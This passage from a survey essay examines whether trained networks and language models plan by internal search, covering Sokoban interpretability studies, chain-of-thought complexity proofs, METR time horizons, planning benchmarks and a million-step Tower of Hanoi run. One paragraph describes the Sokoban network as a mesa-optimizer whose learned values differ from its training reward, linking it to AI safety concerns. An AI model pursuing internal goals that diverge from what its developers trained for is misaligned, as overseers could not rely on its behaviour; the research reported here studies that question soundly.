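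Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. So success on varied problems is not enough to show that a network has learned the procedure a programmer would use. Jenner and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to keep track of the current board, but a network can represent the current position without predicting what will follow from a move.

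### Thinking time in Sokoban

The evidence for internal planning is stronger in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on four-box puzzles, using rewards alone. The network had no built-in planner or separate model of the game, and it ran three layers three times before each action. It solved 99 percent of new puzzles of the standard difficulty, and its performance fell by only 3.5 percent on puzzles with seven boxes.

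Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. In one test, they made the network wait up to ten steps before its first move. On harder puzzles, this raised its success rate by about 5 percent, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. The extra steps gave the network no new information about the puzzle, so the gain must have come from further computation.

A separate search program still helped on the hardest puzzles. A larger version of the network solved 80 percent of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

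Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found a plan in its activations. Their probe could predict more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to send a box in a particular direction, it went that way in about half of the attempts. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 82.5 percent of the time. If they stopped editing, the network usually formed and followed a better plan.

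The network's plan became longer and more accurate during extra thinking steps. The network solved some puzzles only with these steps. Without them, it tended to push the first box in those puzzles onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

The agent also evidently learned to delay action while its plan improved. Early in a puzzle, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. During these walks, the accuracy of the plan improved about 60 percent faster per step than at comparable times. Forcing the agent to think for six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the team trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the walking.

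Bush and colleagues tested whether editing the network's plan could change a whole route. They made 200 puzzles in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which the agent had two ways to reach the boxes. The network normally took the short route. After the researchers edited the plan in the network's last layer, the box took the long route in 80.6 percent of cases and the agent did in 98.8 percent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 4.1 percent of cases for the box and 27.8 percent for the agent.

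Bush and colleagues' probes also showed plans changing before the agent moved. In one puzzle, the network first planned a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. The network extended several plans at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method. In snapshots taken during training, the network benefited more from extra thinking time when its plans were easier for the probes to read.

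These results show that the network forms, uses and revises plans, but a network could do this while holding only one plan for each box at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. They couldn't find activations that recorded the value of competing plans. The thinking time a puzzle needed was also unrelated to the number of positions the A* algorithm had to examine.

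### How the network chooses between routes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, revises that conclusion. The researchers worked out much of the process from the network's weights. The network keeps several maps of the board, each representing movement in one direction. For example, a high value on a square of the "right" map means a box on that square will go right.

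The network builds and chooses routes as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets.
2. At each round of computation, it extends these pieces by a square or so, preferring to continue straight ahead.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route that has hit an obstacle and gradually erase it, so that another route can replace it.
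4. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value survives.

The researchers tested the last step in a puzzle with two equally good routes, one going right and then down, the other down and then right. Both routes appeared in the network at first, but one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "right" and "down" maps, both routes remained active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

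This meets most of the test for search. The network holds two candidates at once, obstacles lower the value of a route that runs into them, and the network picks the route with the higher value. The comparison is limited, though, because the values don't record how long a route is. The network usually picks the shorter route, but only because its pieces join up first. The experiment also tested two routes for one box, so it didn't show that the network compares complete solutions to a puzzle.

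Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and say it proves that such systems exist. The network chooses routes by learned values that differ from its training reward, though the differences found so far are harmless. It is much narrower than the general planners that worry people in AI safety, because its methods for extending a route are specific to moving boxes around a grid.

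This is evidence that ordinary training can produce internal search on tasks where direct rules do badly. Vendrov had allowed an exception for tasks like Sokoban, and the small policies described earlier also had trouble with it. The network's design also helped, because it applies the same weights at every square and can continue a computation from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

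The network's learned search was also limited in how long a route it could find. In the 2024 study, the team adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long but otherwise simple zigzag puzzles. It solved every size up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upward, no matter how much thinking time it had. The later study found that long routes faded inside the network before it could complete them. When the weights that extend routes were multiplied by 1.4, the network could solve a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board.

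## Long tasks carried out by language models

The best public language models can now complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports this figure from measurements that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. It has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year.

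METR calls this length a time horizon. It measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model runs. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a long task, later work has to depend on earlier work.

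The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon lengths. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the newest set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that uncertainty about human times changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

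Even so, models evidently complete long tasks using action sequences that nobody has shown them. The first two premises of the combinatorial argument therefore hold for these tasks, and the question is whether the models succeed by searching.

### Written reasoning as memory

A model that controls the maze robot could produce a new route in several ways. It might follow a known method, such as keeping a hand on the wall, and write down its position after every move. It might combine familiar methods, fetching a key as it did in one maze and avoiding a guard as it did in another. Or it might search by trial and error, writing out two routes, trying each, and dropping the one that hits a wall.

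A language model can produce pages of similar-looking text with or without search. Each token comes from a bounded computation, but later steps can read the text already written, so it serves as a memory. That memory can hold proposals, checks and decisions to backtrack, or only the intermediate results of a fixed procedure, so the length of a model's reasoning is no evidence of search. Even a written comparison of two routes is weak evidence if the model had settled on one before it began to write.

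Researchers can test for search inside a network by making the better route appear blocked. The same test works for long tasks carried out by language models, where researchers can edit text, which is much easier than editing activations.

### What intermediate steps add

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps pairs of them a thousand times. A person would normally follow the swaps one by one to work out where each cup ends up. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this, because it has far fewer than a thousand layers.

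*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on a proof that transformers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may count how many of its inputs are 1. Most complexity theorists believe that the cup problem is outside TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it for lists of every length without intermediate steps, regardless of its training.

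The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the new order of the cups after each swap, because it then needs only the last order and the next swap to continue. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough for problems of this kind. A logarithmic number of steps, about ten for a thousand swaps, adds much less to what the model can solve.

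*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves more generally that a transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to compute what a circuit of T gates computes. Roughly, it works out one gate per step, writes down the result, and rereads it when a later gate takes it as input. With a polynomial number of steps, it can therefore compute whatever polynomial-size circuits can.

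The limit that Jonsson and colleagues proved for small, fast policies still applies to such a model. If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, no polynomial-size circuit can solve every version of the control panel described earlier, so a model that writes only a polynomial number of steps can't either. The results also don't show whether a model uses its written steps to search. It could instead use them for a long calculation, such as following the cups, where each step depends on earlier ones but there are no alternatives to consider.

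### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long models can keep calculating when there is nothing to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The list of words was the plan, so the model never had to decide what to do next.

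In the main test, the models had to give each total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would have had about a 50 percent chance of getting through 69 turns, so accuracy must have been lower on later turns.

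The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the models' own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When they put more wrong totals into it, the models made more mistakes at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the extra mistakes were not carried over from earlier turns. Very large models stayed accurate when a long record contained no errors, but wrong totals still made them less accurate.

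This resembles the problem in imitation learning where one mistake leads to states in which more mistakes are likely, except that here the next step was no harder than before. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will add more errors to a text already full of them. Qwen3 models trained with rewards to reason before answering didn't have this weakness, even when every earlier total was wrong. In models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns reduced the weakness.

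Sinha and colleagues also used this task to measure what models can do without written reasoning. They gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

| Model | Written reasoning | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and others | No | 6 or fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
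| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so size explains little of the difference between them. Six isn't a theoretical limit, because a network can add many numbers in parallel, which it can't do when following the cups. Sinha and colleagues also point out that special training might change the result. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage longer lists.

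The task offers no choices, so none of the gain from reasoning can have come from comparing courses of action. A majority vote over many separate answers improved the results only slightly, so the models needed more sequential steps rather than more candidate answers. Improvement from written reasoning on another long task is therefore weak evidence of search unless that task requires a choice.

### A million moves without a mistake

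In the Tower of Hanoi, the leading reasoning models of 2025 usually succeeded with five or six discs but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, nevertheless got a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to complete the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model had no special training in reasoning. It worked as follows:

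1. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the standard rule for the puzzle, the current arrangement of the discs and the previous move.
2. The model returned the next move and the arrangement that would result.
3. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.
4. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning arrangement to the next call.

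If each call is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model makes one mistake in a thousand calls, its chance of completing the puzzle without voting is about 1 in 10^456. A required lead of three raises that chance to 99.9 percent, because a wrong move then wins the vote only about once in a billion moves. If the model makes one mistake in a hundred calls, a lead of three gives only a 34 percent chance, but a lead of four gives 99 percent. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task requires only slightly more votes per move.

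The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times. But some positions in the full puzzle were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The system generates several candidates for each move and votes by counting how often the model gives each answer. This isn't search in the sense used here, because voting never compares where the moves would lead. The repetition reduces random errors. The method also avoids the weakness that Sinha and colleagues found, because no call has the mistakes of earlier calls in its context.

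This result is strong evidence that a model can execute a known method for as long as necessary, but it's no evidence that the model could have found the method or divided the task into steps, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied both. They note that models usually suggest the same rule without being given one, which is unsurprising for such a famous puzzle.

### Finding the plan

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and tested whether models could work out the plans themselves. For each problem, a model received the formal rules, the starting state and the goal, with worked examples only from other domains. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked whether its plan was valid.

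GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as the planner LAMA, which solved 204. A 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245, compared with 234 for the best planner. The planners ran on one processor core for up to half an hour, while the models used far more computation.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the problems, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string, so that the names gave no hint about what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5's total fell to 152.

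| Domain (45 problems each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With random names | Best of three planners | Longest plan LAMA found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 38 | 21 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 | 62 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 | 212 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 31 | 252 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 | 860 |
| Blocks World | 34 | 31 | 29 | 1,194 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 34 | 1,194 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 | 1,438 |

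In Blocks World, the model's written reasoning often followed a simple known method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Executing this method doesn't require comparing plans. However, the model chose the method itself, which neither of the earlier experiments required.

The problems with random names are better evidence that the model did more than recall. It often recognized Sokoban, Blocks World, Floortile and Transport from their structure alone, so it might have remembered methods for them. It never identified the other four domains in its reasoning, yet it solved 134 of their problems with random names, compared with 141 with normal names. It must at least have adapted general methods to rules it didn't recognize, which supports recombination.

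The model may also have searched. Its reasoning was much longer when the names were random, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, but keeping track of meaningless names also takes extra text. Corrêa and colleagues describe a mixture of domain-specific methods and general problem solving, and they don't identify which plans came from a rule and which came from trying alternatives.

Success rates by domain also don't show whether the model relies mainly on rules or on search. It did worst in Sokoban, where small policies do badly and search helps. This could be because it relies mainly on rules, or because its written search is too short or careless. It did nearly as badly in Rovers, although a short list of rules solved all 90 competition problems in that domain. The model did worse than the planners in three of the four domains with the longest plans, so some of its failures were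 probably slips in writing out hundreds of actions.

### Trial and error in software work

Software tasks allow trial and error that planning benchmarks without tools do not. An agent can run its program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. If it works on a copy, a failed attempt does no harm. Running the program shows exactly what each attempt leads to, as the rules of chess do for each move. An agent that tries several repairs on copies and keeps the one that passes the tests is searching in the narrow sense, even if it never compares the repairs in its reasoning. An agent that fixes each fault as it appears and never returns to an earlier version is closer to a controller.

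METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. But METR also explains that models often write a program in one go where people would develop it through repeated changes. This looks more like recombining familiar pieces of code than trial and error, although the model may have compared designs in its reasoning first.

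METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If random slips had accumulated over the work and left the model with a 50 percent chance on every task, the six runs would have been all successes or all failures on only about 3 percent of tasks. Most of its failures must therefore have come from obstacles that it could not get past on any attempt. Greater reliability per step wouldn't remove those obstacles, but learning a missing skill or searching better might.

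Trial and error also depends on recognizing success. METR's November update included tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however. Faisal reports that one recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline above the bar on the design task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

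Results on everyday work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Faisal also cites calculations by the writer Ramez Naam from data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about their internal use of AI. Naam estimated that the time horizon for real tasks at an 80 percent success rate was 9 minutes for one company and 16 for the other, while extrapolations from METR's chart were more than thirty times as long.

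A defender of the combinatorial argument could say this gap exists because models complete long tasks through search, which works only where they can check each attempt. But developers also need a checkable result to reward a model in training, so the same gap would appear if models had learned better rules for checkable work. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by letting agents run their programs on some tasks but not on others of the same kind. If success on the longest tasks depends on testing alternatives, it should fall sharply when the agent gets only one attempt.
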